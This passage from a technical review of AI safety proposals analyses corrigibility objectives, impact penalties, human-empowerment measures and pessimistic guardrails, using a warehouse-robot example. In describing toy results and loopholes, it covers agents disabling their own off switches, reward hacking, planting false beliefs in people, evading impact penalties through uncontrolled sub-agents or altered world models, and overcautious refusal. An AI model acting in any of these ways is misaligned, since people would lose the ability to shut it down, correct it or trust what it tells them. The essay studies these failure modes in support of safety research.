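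The error ε_model is the largest error over every possible history, including those nobody has seen. The abstract describes learning to a given mean-squared error, an average that can be small even when the error in a rare case is huge. Nayebi's work on lower bounds suggests that a small error over every history is unattainable. It argues that with many states and limited samples, training leaves rare, high-loss states uncovered, which makes reward hacking, in which an agent scores well on the learned objective while violating the intended one, inevitable somewhere. The paper advises concentrating on the situations that matter most for safety. But the failure bound would then hold only in those situations, and it doesn't prevent a planner from leaving them.

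Truthfulness also requires much more identification than a one-line table entry suggests. In Nayebi's definition, every sentence the agent can send has a truth set, the set of states and observations in which it is true. For "aisle 3 is clear", someone has to specify the matching region in the space of 512 numbers. An agent that speaks ordinary English would need a truth set for every English sentence about its surroundings, which is close to a full translation. The designers could reduce this work by limiting the robot to twenty stock sentences, or avoid it by keeping the robot silent, since a silent robot never lies.

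But people need information to use their control. Nayebi shows that corrigibility alone guarantees no benefit. If acting is worth −2, shutting down is worth −1 and the person approves everything, a perfectly corrigible agent will act and produce −2 every time. The guarantee of benefit assumes a vigilant overseer, who turns the agent off whenever acting looks worse than shutting down, given what they have seen and been told. A manager who hears only about aisles will approve the plan that ruins the vaccines. The robot also makes a decision every second, too many for any manager to consider individually, so in practice people would approve longer plans and know less about each step.

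For today's language models, Nayebi suggests checking truthfulness against retrieved documents and measuring impact as a distance in latent space. These signals work for chats of about 4,000 tokens (a token is a short piece of text), but agents that run for hours would need richer training data. Distance in latent space also may not reflect how much a change matters to people.

### More than one round

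Nayebi's multi-step theorem extends the game to T rounds. The agent can now create sub-agents, which must inherit its five objectives. A number between 0 and 1 tracks the gradual loss of human control, and each action raises it by an amount the designers assign to that action. If the agent makes no errors, it stays corrigible throughout.

With errors, the guarantee weakens very quickly as the number of rounds increases. The failure bound is linear in the errors, but it also contains the factor 1 + 1/γ + … + 1/γᵀ⁻¹, which grows exponentially with the number of rounds. Here γ is the discount factor, the value of a reward next round relative to the same reward this round. The proof also requires all three margins to exceed a threshold that rises with γ. With the weights in the table, γ must be below about 0.017, so the agent must value a reward this round almost sixty times as much as the same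 reward next round. At γ = 0.01 and errors of 0.001, the bound is 16 per cent for one round and more than 100 per cent for two, which makes it uninformative.

Choosing better weights helps only a little. Nayebi gives 1/3 as the limit on γ when c_min is −1, but gets that figure by raising one weight while ignoring the others. The low-impact weight has to stay below the three weights above it, and all four raise the threshold. Meeting all the conditions requires γ below 1/11, and the factor for ten rounds then exceeds two billion. For higher values of γ, Nayebi suggests clipping the rewards but doesn't calculate how that would affect the margins.

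The theorem's other two parts are also weak. Over 100 rounds without a failure, it guarantees only that the chance of the control meter passing 0.9 is at most 99.6 per cent. It guarantees a net benefit only if every safe round yields the highest possible task reward. The single-round theorem, which covers only one decision, is therefore the result that matters in practice.

### Whether human survival needs a sixth objective

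In the same online discussion, a commenter wanted the core objectives to include "don't kill all the humans", arguing that corrigibility requires this because dead people can't correct anything. Nayebi answered that it fits into the low-impact term as another auxiliary quantity, just as the working off switch does, so it doesn't need a sixth objective. That term ranks fourth, which the commenter thought was rather low for human survival, since deference and an off switch are pointless if nobody is left to use them. Nayebi replied that designers could put survival second, but that fourth was enough because killing everyone would destroy so many ways of intervening at once that the low-impact term would in effect forbid it.

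This keeps the number of objectives at five, but only by moving the list inside one of them. Under the 2025 definition, the switch works if an off command would shut the agent down, even if nobody is alive to give the command. So if the switch is the only auxiliary, an approved action that unexpectedly kills everyone counts as having no impact. The published version of *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2026) adds an auxiliary for whether anyone or anything outside the agent could still press the switch. This protects people near the switch, but not everyone else. Nayebi correctly states that the proofs need no particular choice of auxiliaries, since they show only that the agent avoids changing whatever is on the list.

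Each added auxiliary also weakens the error bound, because the low-impact term is the average change across auxiliaries. If every auxiliary is a yes-or-no quantity, flipping one out of two changes the average by only a half, and the bound in the worked example rises from 7.4 to 18 per cent. With three auxiliaries the bound is 39 per cent, and with five the third margin is zero and there is no guarantee. Designers could fix this by penalising the largest change instead of the average, and the proofs would still work.

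A list of what people need for control may still be easier to complete than a list of harms. It can leave out the vaccines, but it must include everything people need to notice a problem and act on it, such as being alive, awake, free from threats and able to reach the controls. They must also be able to judge what the agent tells them. Nayebi acknowledges that a truthful message can omit crucial information, and relies on the low-impact term to deal with that. An agent that wins approval by cleverly selecting true statements poses the same problem that davidad encountered with superhuman persuasion.

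### Ranking objectives under uncertainty

Another objection is that ranked objectives work only if the agent is nearly certain about the top ones. Under a strict ranking, the agent considers its second objective only when two plans tie on the first. Suppose the robot's first objective is that the switch should still work tomorrow. The probability of this differs slightly from plan to plan, so no two plans tie, and the robot spends all day guarding the switch and moves no pallets.

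Nayebi replied that the safety objectives apply to a single step at a time. The agent satisfies the deference objective just by waiting, and the low-impact objective compares one step with doing nothing. Only the task reward depends on the distant future, and it has the lowest priority. The commenter who had raised the objection accepted that the mathematics achieves this, but thought it would be challenging to build a real AI that is short-sighted about exactly these objectives.

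The theorem's weights avoid the problem of ties, but uncertainty is still a problem because of c_min. Setting c_min to −1 assumes that any impact is total, so that human survival, for example, goes from certain to impossible, whereas most actions only shift probabilities. Suppose human survival is the only auxiliary, and a plan has a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone. With the table's fourth-place weight of 0.1, this risk lowers the agent's score by 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, while the plan may add up to 0.02 in weighted task reward. The agent would then ask for permission to carry it out. In second place, with a weight of 0.7, the same risk would carry a penalty of 0.07 and the task could not outweigh it, so the commenter was right to ask about the position. Even there, the task could outweigh any risk below about 2.9 per cent. To rule out a one-in-a-million risk from fourth place, the task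 weight would have to be below 0.00000005, and a modelling error of 0.001 would then completely outweigh the task.

### Human power as the single protected quantity

Some proposals protect human control through one quantity instead of five. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) discusses giving an AI the primary goal of being turned off. Such an AI has no reason to resist shutdown, but it violates the criterion that an agent must not seek its own shutdown, and it might misbehave to make people turn it off.

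Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose that an AI should look after people's power, meaning their ability to achieve a wide range of goals. In their newer version, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), they derive the measure from axioms. A goal is any set of states that a person might want to reach. The robot estimates the probability C that the person would reach each goal if they pursued it, with a discount for delay. In the form they favour, the person's power in bits is

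log₂ Σ C²,

where the sum runs over all possible goals. If the only goals are to reach one of four exits, and a worker can certainly reach whichever she chooses, she has log₂ 4 = 2 bits of power. If pallets block two exits, she has 1 bit. If all four are open but she has only a 50 per cent chance of reaching the one she wants, she has none, the same as with a single certain exit. The robot then combines everyone's power over time, in a way that gives extra protection to those who have least.

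The robot doesn't need to know what anyone wants, and nobody has to list fire exits as something to protect. The robot would count a blocked exit as a loss because the blockage makes a possible goal harder to reach. Heitzig and Potham argue that most of the measure depends on the structure of the world model, such as which actions lead to which states. In their view, only the parts about habits, social norms and people's expectations of one another have significant semantic content.

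That understates how much somebody has to identify. The robot must know which parts of its model are people and which events are their actions, and Heitzig and Potham expect difficulty deciding who counts as human in very large settings. The goals must also cover every state in the model, so this single number depends on all the variables and on how finely the model divides the world. Suppose a worker can use a tablet to produce any of 1,000 pallet arrangements, and can also walk home unaided. A broken ankle that only stops the worker walking home lowers the number by about 0.0014 bits, and two extra pallet arrangements would more than offset that. Heitzig and Potham warn that a poor choice of goals or level of detail could lead to wishful thinking. Because they also expect their measure to miss some important aspects of power, they want the robot to favour high-scoring actions without always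 taking the highest-scoring one.

Protecting people's power can also conflict with letting them switch the agent off. In one of Heitzig and Potham's toy models, the robot has a pause button and a destroy button, and can disable either. It usually leaves the pause button working but disables the destroy button, because people would permanently lose its help if they destroyed it. Heitzig and Potham also expect that such a robot might give people false beliefs about one another when this helps them coordinate. Nayebi's objectives penalise both behaviours. Heitzig and Potham leave open whether such behaviour is undesirable, since it occurs only when it raises human power as the robot measures it. But people need an off switch most when the robot's measurements are wrong. In the toy model, the robot also disables the pause button if it estimates that people would lose too much power while it is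 paused, so a robot that greatly overestimates its own usefulness would disable both buttons.

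## The view that impact penalties need no list of variables

Heitzig and Potham's robot would count a blocked fire exit as a loss even though nobody told it to protect fire exits. Some years earlier, researchers studying side effects tried a similar idea, using quantities that are easier to compute because they concern what the agent itself can still do. Their methods penalize the agent for any change it makes to the world. A warehouse robot penalized for every disruption has a reason to leave the exit clear and the vaccines in the fridge, even if its designers thought of neither.

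*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) explains why an impact penalty might work without a list of variables. Designers can usually describe a task, but not everything the agent should leave alone while doing it. People have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, so a penalty for large changes is a rough substitute for the missing description.

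### Two measures of change

At each step, the agent's score is its task reward minus β · d(s, s′), where s is the state it has reached, s′ is the baseline (for now, the result of doing nothing), d measures how far s departs from s′, and β sets the weight of the penalty. Unlike a ban, a penalty lets the agent break eggs to make an omelette but still gives it a reason not to break a vase on the way to the kitchen.

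Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, propose a measure based on which states the agent can still reach. They define the reachability of state y from state x as

R(x; y) = max E[γᴺ],

where N is the number of steps the trip takes, γ is a discount for delay, and the maximum is over all the ways the agent could behave. R is 1 if the agent is already at y and 0 if it can never get there. Relative reachability is the average loss of access across the set S of all states:

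d(s, s′) = (1/|S|) Σ max(R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0).

In a simple example, a room has six squares in two rows of three. A robot must get from the top left square to the top right one, and a vase stands between them. Driving straight through takes two moves and breaks the vase. Going around by the bottom row takes four. The robot can be in any of five squares while the vase is whole and any of six once it is broken, so there are 11 states. With γ set to 1, the penalty depends on which states the robot can reach, not how quickly. While the vase is whole, the robot can reach all 11 states, because it could still break the vase later. Afterwards it can reach only six. The penalty for breaking the vase is therefore 5/11 of β, and there is no penalty for going around. If the robot loses one point per move and the penalty is applied once, it goes around whenever β is above 4.4.

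Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replace states with goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), is the one that Nayebi adapted for his low-impact term. The designers supply some auxiliary reward functions, which the agent never pursues. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the most the agent could collect under auxiliary reward i if it took action a now and then did its best, and let ∅ be the action of doing nothing. The penalty for a is

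Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅).

Suppose the room with the vase has two auxiliary rewards. One gives a point for each step that the vase is whole, and the other gives a point for each step that the robot is in the top right square. With a discount of 0.9, doing nothing for one step leaves 10 points attainable on the vase reward and 7.29 on the other. Driving into the vase changes these figures to 1 and 8.1, a total change of 9.81. Dividing that by the 17.29 points attainable after doing nothing gives a penalty of 0.57. Moving down instead leaves the vase reward at 10 and lowers the other to 6.56, for a penalty of 0.04. Over the whole trip, the penalties total 0.68 for the straight route and 0.18 for the detour.

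### Why neither measure seemed to need an ontology

Relative reachability depends only on which states lead to which others. Shuffling the robot's 512 numbers, or recoding the states in any other one-to-one way, would therefore leave the penalty unchanged. A plain distance between two lists of numbers can change when the states are recoded, which is why a relocated shelf could outweigh a broken leg.

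Turner and colleagues went further and drew their auxiliary rewards at random, so the rewards carried no information about what people value. They argue that the ability to achieve one goal is correlated with the ability to achieve most others. In the room with the vase, a random reward function has a 5/11 chance of giving its highest value to a state in which the vase is whole. With five such functions, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − (6/11)⁵, or 95 per cent. In that case, breaking the vase makes at least one function's highest-valued state unreachable for the robot.

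Turner and colleagues tested the method in five tiny grid worlds, where an agent could, for example, wedge a crate into a corner, bump into a person or disable its own off switch. An agent using the method with 30 random auxiliary rewards and a perfect model for planning behaved as intended in all five worlds, while an ordinary agent failed in three. In the crate world, five random rewards were enough.

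### The SafeLife experiment

Those worlds had only dozens of states. In *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), Wainwright and Eckersley introduced a much harder test, and judged that both measures needed further research before they could be used in large, changing environments. SafeLife is a video game based on Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell on a grid lives or dies depending on how many of its neighbours are alive. The agent moves around the grid, creating and destroying cells. It earns points for a task, such as building grey cells in marked areas, and nothing for sparing the green cells. The side-effect score measures how far the green cells at the end differ from the pattern that would have developed without the agent.

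In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) needed a simpler auxiliary reward than random rewards over raw observations, which an agent in SafeLife would take far too long to learn. They let the agent move at random for 100,000 steps and trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture and then reconstructs it, on what the agent saw. The autoencoder reduced each picture to a single number, which became the only auxiliary reward, although nobody had picked it for its meaning. The agent spent a million steps learning how to raise this number. During the last 3.9 million steps, it learned the task and was penalized for any change in its ability to raise the number.

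They compared this agent with two trained without a penalty, using the standard algorithms PPO and DQN. Another agent used a random projection of the picture in place of the autoencoder's number, and a "naive" agent was penalized for every cell that differed from the start of the level. The table shows AUP's results relative to PPO's, and the naive agent's relative to AUP's.

| Task | AUP's reward | AUP's side effects | Naive agent |
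|---|---|---|---|
| Build, few green cells | Higher | 28% of PPO's | Less reward, also few side effects |
| Remove red cells | About equal | About 75% | Less reward, fewer side effects |
| Build, more green cells | Lower | 63% | Less reward, fewer side effects |
| Build while new cells appear at random | 111% of PPO's | 39% | Usually no reward at all |

A single unlabelled variable was enough to prevent between a quarter and almost three-quarters of the damage. This is probably the best experimental support for the view that an agent can avoid damaging things nobody has identified. However, the random projection did little except in the last task, where it prevented 48 per cent of the damage, so the choice of variable mattered.

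The experiment is weaker evidence about how few variables are enough in general. In a separate set of runs on the first task, the same settings left just over half of PPO's side effects, rather than 28 per cent. Four or eight auxiliary rewards gave surprisingly poor results, and compressing the picture into more than one number usually made the damage worse. Turner and colleagues found that the agent had more trouble learning auxiliary rewards built from more numbers, so one variable may have done best because it was the easiest to learn, rather than because it held all the information the agent needed. The green cells were also visible, unlike a worker's back injury. SafeLife's designers chose the green cells, so the game does not settle what counts as a side effect. *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020), which also used the game, says it is challenging to define a side-effect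 metric that applies to many settings.

None of these experiments used a learned world model. Krakovna and colleagues computed the results of inaction with a perfect simulator, and the SafeLife agents learned by trial and error without planning. The warehouse owners therefore can't tell from the SafeLife result how either measure would behave inside their robot's model. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, found the literature on impact in imperfect world models lacking and proposed experiments in toy models. Later papers adapt the penalty to other settings. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) derives a penalty from the values of imagined situations. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, apply a penalty to agents that write code and play text games, using overseers' scores in place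 of attainable goals.

### What the agent should be compared with

The choice of baseline also creates problems. Krakovna and colleagues tried comparing the agent's current state with its starting state. In one of their grid worlds, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer. The customer's eating it would be irreversible, so the agent took the sushi off the belt to keep the world as it was.

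Comparing with a world in which the agent never acted removes this incentive but creates an incentive for offsetting. For example, an agent might earn a reward for saving a vase from falling off a belt. The vase breaks in the baseline world, so after collecting the reward, the agent puts the vase back on the belt to match the baseline. The stepwise inaction baseline solves this by comparing each action with doing nothing for that step only. The agent receives one penalty for moving the vase and then has no reason to undo its work.

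But some offsetting is useful. Lindner and colleagues discuss a robot that opens the front door to go shopping and lets in a wind that will knock over a vase. Under the stepwise baseline, the robot is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door, even if it then closes the door, so the penalty gives it no reason to close it. They conclude that an agent should undo changes that were only a means to the task, but not changes that were the purpose of the task. The warehouse robot should shut the cold store's door behind it, but should not return rescued vaccines to the sun. To tell these cases apart, it has to know what the task was for.

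Delayed effects are easier to handle, but only with a good model. Suppose an auxiliary reward gives one point for every step the agent stays switched on, and the agent will shut down unless it disables its off switch within two steps. With a discount factor of 0.996, disabling the switch now makes 250 points attainable. Doing nothing now leaves 249 attainable, because the agent can still disable the switch at the next step. The penalty before scaling is therefore only 1, when it should be about 250. Turner and colleagues fix this by having the agent predict several steps of inaction after each option and compare the results. Their agent that had no model could not do this, so it disabled the switch.

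Doing nothing may also be dangerous. If a car is driving on a winding road, inaction at almost any moment leads to a crash, so the agent would get no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, which would be wrecked in the baseline anyway. Designers could use a safer default, such as following the road, but then they have to work out what is safe for each task. Lindner and colleagues add that in chaotic environments even a harmless move leads to a very different future. A high β then stops the agent from moving, and a low one may allow real damage. Better predictions make this worse, because the agent foresees more differences. They want a measure that ignores a change in the weather but not a hurricane, and such a measure would need some notion of which changes are bad.

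### Growing power, and harm that costs the agent nothing

AUP penalizes gains in ability as well as losses, which matters for a guarantee about resource acquisition. An agent facing shutdown can increase what it is able to achieve by disabling the off switch. When Turner and colleagues penalized only losses, their agent disabled the switch, but with the full penalty it did not. However, Krakovna and colleagues note that penalizing gains also discourages useful changes.

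An agent can get around this penalty. Naiff and Goel describe a result by Stuart Armstrong, in which the agent builds a second agent that it doesn't control. The first agent's own abilities barely change, so its penalty is small, while the second agent is free to gather resources. Persuading a person to act on its behalf could have the same effect. Relative reachability has a different weakness, because it counts only losses and a powerful agent can reverse almost anything. If the warehouse robot could order an identical vase, breaking the old one would put no state permanently out of reach. This weakness is more alarming if the model records only that somebody is working at each station, because the robot could then restore the recorded state by replacing a worker it had injured.

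Both measures are also defined from the agent's position. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026), which studies how an AI might learn to care for people, objects that AUP protects the agent's own options and not other people's. If an injury leaves a worker unable to climb stairs, the robot can still move as many pallets as before. AUP penalizes the injury only if some auxiliary reward happens to depend on it.

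### Where identification returns

Relative reachability doesn't depend on how the states are named, but it does change when states are merged or split, as the vase example shows. If the model records only the robot's position, the room has six states and breaking the vase carries no penalty. If the model also records whether the vase is broken and whether the robot has left tracks in some dust on the middle square of the bottom row, the room has 20 states. Breaking the vase puts seven of them out of reach, and so does leaving tracks in the dust. The route through the vase and the route through the dust therefore carry the same penalty, so a robot that moves at all takes the shorter one and breaks the vase.

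Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that people value access to some states much more than others, and suggest learning weights from human feedback. This would correct the example, but the weights would describe what people value. The researchers also admit that the exact measure is intractable beyond grid worlds, because it compares all pairs of states. If each of the warehouse robot's 512 numbers could take only two values, there would be about 10³⁰⁸ pairs of states. A practical version would have to use representative states, which someone or something must choose.

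With AUP, the designer must instead choose the auxiliary rewards. If the vase reward is removed from the earlier example, leaving only the one for standing in the top right square, the straight route has a total penalty of 0.22 and the detour 0.43, so the penalty pushes the robot towards breaking the vase. Random rewards over all 11 states would probably prevent this, but only because those states already distinguish a whole vase from a broken one.

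Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, give a principled way to choose the auxiliary rewards. They assume that the agent will learn its true objective later, and show that until then it should balance its present reward against its ability to achieve a range of future tasks. The auxiliary rewards become a guess about what people might ask for. Making this guess is much easier than giving a complete account of human values, but it still has to include tasks that depend on the vaccines.

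Even a good choice may not last. Naiff and Goel point out that an agent may change its model as it learns more about the world, and its measure of impact could then stop matching what people mean by impact. An agent could also gain by altering its model so that its plans only appear to have little impact.

Their best argument for the approach is that impact should be easier to specify than value. People who disagree about whether an invasion is good can agree that it is a large change. Designers can also err on the side of counting too much, and can use rough proxies, such as treating the Moon's disappearance as a warning even if nobody values the Moon for its own sake. I find no flaw in this as an argument for needing less precision, but the approach still needs a model that represents the right distinctions.

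Setting the penalty weight β requires a similar judgement. Naiff and Goel describe starting with β so high that the agent does nothing, then lowering it until the agent completes its task. This is safe only if the agent becomes useful before it becomes harmful, and if people would notice the harm in time.

Neither measure guarantees safety, because a large enough task reward outweighs any finite penalty. Overman and Bayati prove a limit on the long-run rate of bad outcomes for their version, but their method requires observing whether each action caused a loss. Someone must therefore first define what counts as a loss.

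### Naming variables without choosing their values

Two other proposals accept that people must point to some variables, but spare them from saying what values those variables should have.

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) uses the term "delicate state" for parts of the world for which people find it hard to specify a reward, and which an agent could easily damage by deliberately manipulating them. A person's political beliefs are an example. Designers can remove a recommender system's incentive to influence those beliefs without having to specify which beliefs it should produce.

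The designers split the state into a delicate part z and the rest. An agent has an incentive to control z if its actions affect z and z in turn affects its reward. To remove this incentive, the designers have the agent score each action a by the reward it would bring if z developed as it would have under some default action, whatever a really does to z. Changing z therefore can't raise an action's score.

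In their simplest test, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point. The short path earns 10, but a person is standing in the way, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and collects 10 points. When the designers treat the person's position as delicate, the agent calculates as if the person will stay on the path, so it sees no point in pushing and takes the long path. If the person ends up in the river by accident, the agent takes the short path and has no reason to help them out.

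The main limitation is that an agent with no incentive to change z also has no incentive to protect it. Farquhar and colleagues therefore require z to be stable, meaning that side effects are unlikely to damage it. Political beliefs may be fairly stable, but a worker's ankle near a moving forklift is not. If the warehouse owners classed injury as delicate, the robot would never hurt a worker as a means to an end, but it might still drive over someone's foot on its way to a pallet.

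A simulated recommender system showed the same problem. Treating users' preferences as delicate made them drift more slowly without meaningfully reducing accuracy. It didn't stop the drift, because simulated users grew more interested in whatever they saw, so even random recommendations changed their preferences. The method also needs a causal graph with the delicate variables marked, and Farquhar and colleagues concede that it is unclear how to divide reality in this way.

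*Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) describes an agent that can ask for permission to change features of its world. The agent sorts these features into those it may change, those it must not change, and those it is unsure about. It treats every feature it is unsure about as forbidden until someone gives permission, and considers only plans that leave all forbidden features as they were. A theorem about omitted variables, discussed later, also supports holding everything unmentioned fixed.

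Asking a person about every feature would be too tedious, so the agent asks only about features that some best plan would change. In one example, a robot has to cross a room to reach a switch. It might dirty a carpet, move either of two boxes or open a door, so these four features are relevant. A third box and another door are irrelevant because no best plan would change them, whatever the person's answers were.

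If the robot can ask only a few questions, it chooses those that minimise its worst-case regret, which is how much worse off it could be than if it had asked something else. Suppose it can ask one question, and its safe route takes 60 seconds, crossing the carpet would take 30, and moving a box would take 40. If it asks about the carpet, the worst case is that the carpet is forbidden and the box was allowed, which wastes 20 seconds. If it asks about the box, it could waste 30, so it asks about the carpet. In 1,500 simulated rooms with ten carpets each, Zhang and colleagues' algorithm found the best questions much faster than an exhaustive search. A poor question only wastes time, because the robot still changes nothing without permission.

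Of the proposals here, this one best supports the claim that a few variables can be enough, because the number of questions depends on what the agent's plans would change, not on everything people value. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, the sequel, addresses the case where there is no safe plan at the start. But Zhang and colleagues assume that the agent knows exactly how its world works and that its features are things a person can recognise, like carpets and boxes. The warehouse robot could only ask whether it may change number 207, and nobody could answer without first working out what that number tracks.

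## The view that caution can cover what is not identified

Asking for permission works only for features that people can recognise, so some researchers would rather make the agent cautious about everything it is unsure of, including variables that nobody has found in its model. The agent can plan for the worst plausible world, refuse actions that would be harmful under a plausible hypothesis, or choose at random among reasonably good plans. Designers must still supply a trustworthy mentor, a variable that stands for harm, or a safe source of plans.

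### Planning for the worst plausible world

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, note that designers could forbid all bad outcomes if they could define them, but that they can't define them all in a complex environment. Their agent is a reinforcement learner, which tries to maximize its reward. It assigns weights to a list of candidate world models and updates them by Bayes' rule as it makes observations. Before each step, it selects models from the highest weight down until their combined weight exceeds a fraction β of the total. It then picks the plan with the highest worst-case reward across those models.

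Suppose the warehouse robot gives weights of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02 to three models, and β is 0.95, so it plans with the first two. A fast route is worth 0.9 in the first model and 0.1 in the second, while a slow route is worth 0.6 and 0.5. An agent that averaged over the models would take the fast route. The pessimistic agent takes the slow route, because its worst case is 0.5 rather than 0.1. If β rises to 0.99, the robot also plans with the third model. If that model predicts no reward for either route, both worst cases are 0 and the pessimistic agent has no basis for choosing.

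The agent then hands the decision to a mentor, who may be a person or a policy already known to be safe. It also draws a world model and a model of the mentor at random, according to their weights, and uses them to estimate how much reward the mentor would collect. If this exceeds the agent's worst-case estimate of its own reward by more than a random margin, the mentor acts. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and that the chance that it asks for help shrinks towards zero.

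Their safety theorem is about events that have never happened. Take any such event E, for example the robot making a shelf collapse. Alongside the true world model, the list contains a twin that makes identical predictions until E happens and then predicts zero reward for ever. As long as E has not happened, no observation can separate the twin from the truth, so the ratio of their weights never changes. If β is high enough to include the twin, any action that would cause E has a worst case of 0, and the agent does something else or defers. The probability that the agent never becomes the first to cause E is at least

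1 − (1 − β)/(c · w),

where w is the initial weight of the true model and c is the twin's weight divided by w.

Nobody has to define E or even know that it is possible, so the same theorem covers a blocked fire exit and a ruined shipment of vaccines. But the pessimism has to be extreme. If w is 0.1 and c is 1/1,000, a 99 per cent guarantee requires a β of 0.999999. Letting the mentor act for a while first can raise w, as Cohen and Hutter point out, but it can't raise c, because the data never distinguish the twin from the truth. If the initial weights halve for each extra bit needed to write a model down, and E takes 40 bits to describe, 1 − β has to be below about 10⁻¹⁵.

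The theorem also applies to good events, such as the robot's first use of a better layout. Some events are unavoidable, such as the start of a new year. One twin predicts zero reward for any action after midnight on New Year's Eve. If the agent takes that twin into account, every plan has a worst case of zero when midnight comes, and the mentor has to take the first action of the year. Cohen and Hutter assume that real rewards are always above zero, so the first reward rules out the twin and the agent carries on.

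The guarantee allows E to happen when the mentor chooses the action, so people must trust the mentor to avoid it. The mentor can do this without recognising the danger. A forklift driver may not know that a certain sequence of forty pallet moves would bring down a shelf, but is very unlikely to carry out that sequence by accident. The guarantee also stops covering an event once it has happened, so it is more useful against a first shelf collapse than against bruised toes, which have already happened in every warehouse.

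The list must also contain the true model and a twin for each event that matters. The twin must compute from past observations and actions when E occurs, so that it predicts zero reward at the right moment. Cohen and Hutter ensure this by including every model up to some level of computational complexity, and their models take the entire history as input. A practical robot that plans from 512 numbers would have no such twin for anything its encoder discards, such as the difference between a man with a broken ankle and a man eating lunch.

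Cohen and Hutter offer no tractable algorithm for a powerful agent of this kind, though milder pessimism has worked in practice. Developers often train language models on a learned score that estimates what people prefer. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), training on an ordinary score went much better with a penalty that kept the model close to its starting behaviour, while training on a pessimistic score went better without the penalty. That experiment supports pessimism about a score, which is much narrower than pessimism about how the world works.

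### A bound on the probability of harm

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, propose a guardrail that could check the actions of any agent. It singles out one variable, H, which equals 1 if harm occurs and 0 otherwise. Each hypothesis about the world gives a probability of harm for each action in each context. The guardrail blocks an action if a cautious but plausible hypothesis puts this probability above a chosen limit. Bengio and colleagues compare the hypotheses to a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the data, where one member is right but nobody knows which. The committee can be sure it isn't underestimating the risk if it adopts the highest estimate, though it may want to discount members whose theories are less plausible.

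If the observations are independent draws from the same process, the guardrail uses the hypothesis τ that maximises

P(τ | D) · P(H = 1 | x, τ, D),

where D is the data so far and x is the proposed action and its context. Bengio and colleagues prove that after enough observations, the true probability of harm is no greater than the probability this hypothesis gives. With enough data, the true hypothesis ends up with the largest weight. From then on, another hypothesis can have a larger product only if it predicts more harm. The theorem does not say how many observations are enough.

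Suppose the robot's proposed action is to drive fast down aisle 3, the limit is 1 per cent, and there are three hypotheses about how often people are in the aisle.

| Hypothesis | Weight | Chance of injury | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost always empty | 0.90 | 0.01% | 0.00009 |
| Sometimes occupied | 0.09 | 2% | 0.0018 |
| Often occupied | 0.01 | 30% | 0.003 |

"Often occupied" has the largest product, so the guardrail uses its 30 per cent and refuses the trip. Averaging over the hypotheses would give about 0.5 per cent and let the robot through, which would be a mistake if the aisle is sometimes occupied. If more footage then moves the weights to 0.999, 0.00099 and 0.00001, "almost always empty" has the largest product and the guardrail permits the trip.

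But suppose the danger is a loose shelf in the next aisle, which has a 5 per cent chance of falling on someone when a fast forklift shakes the floor. None of the three hypotheses includes shelves. More footage of an empty aisle only adds weight to the first, so the guardrail permits fast driving at an estimated risk of 0.01 per cent, which is 500 times too low. The robot has never driven fast there, so nothing in its data contradicts the estimate. The theorem requires the true hypothesis to start with some weight, but here the true hypothesis isn't one of the three. Bengio and colleagues note that the weights then settle on whichever hypotheses are closest to the truth. Even after many accidents, the robot would therefore only settle on the least wrong of the three.

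Designers could add a catch-all hypothesis that the aisle is almost always empty but fast driving is dangerous in some unspecified way. Footage can't lower its weight relative to plain "almost always empty", because both predict the same footage. If the catch-all starts with a hundredth of the plain hypothesis's weight and gives a 5 per cent chance of injury, its weight multiplied by its chance of injury is always larger than the plain hypothesis's, and the guardrail never lets the robot drive fast. The guardrail then behaves like the pessimistic agent, but without a mentor to break the deadlock. Bengio and colleagues suggest a mentor as one way to limit overcaution.

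An agent's actions affect what it sees next, so its observations are not independent. The true hypothesis may therefore never dominate, but it is unlikely to lose almost all of its initial weight. The guardrail keeps every hypothesis whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that hypothesis and those ranked above it, then uses the highest harm prediction in that set. If α is less than δ times the initial weight of the true hypothesis, then with probability at least 1 − δ this prediction is never too low for any action at any time.

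With the weights in the table, an α of 0.05 keeps the first two hypotheses and gives a bound of 2 per cent. If all three hypotheses started with equal weights, the bound holds with a probability of about 85 per cent. Lowering α to 0.005 raises that probability to about 98.5 per cent, but it also adds the "often occupied" hypothesis, which raises the bound to 30 per cent.

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail in a gambling game with ten options, where a payout above a certain size causes an explosion and ends the game. The agent began with 1,024 equally weighted hypotheses about the payouts. With α close to 0, the guardrail refused almost everything, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α close to 1, it refused very little, and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it did about as well as averaging over the hypotheses. The theorem guarantees nothing in this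 game unless α is below 1/1,024, which is at the cautious end of the range.

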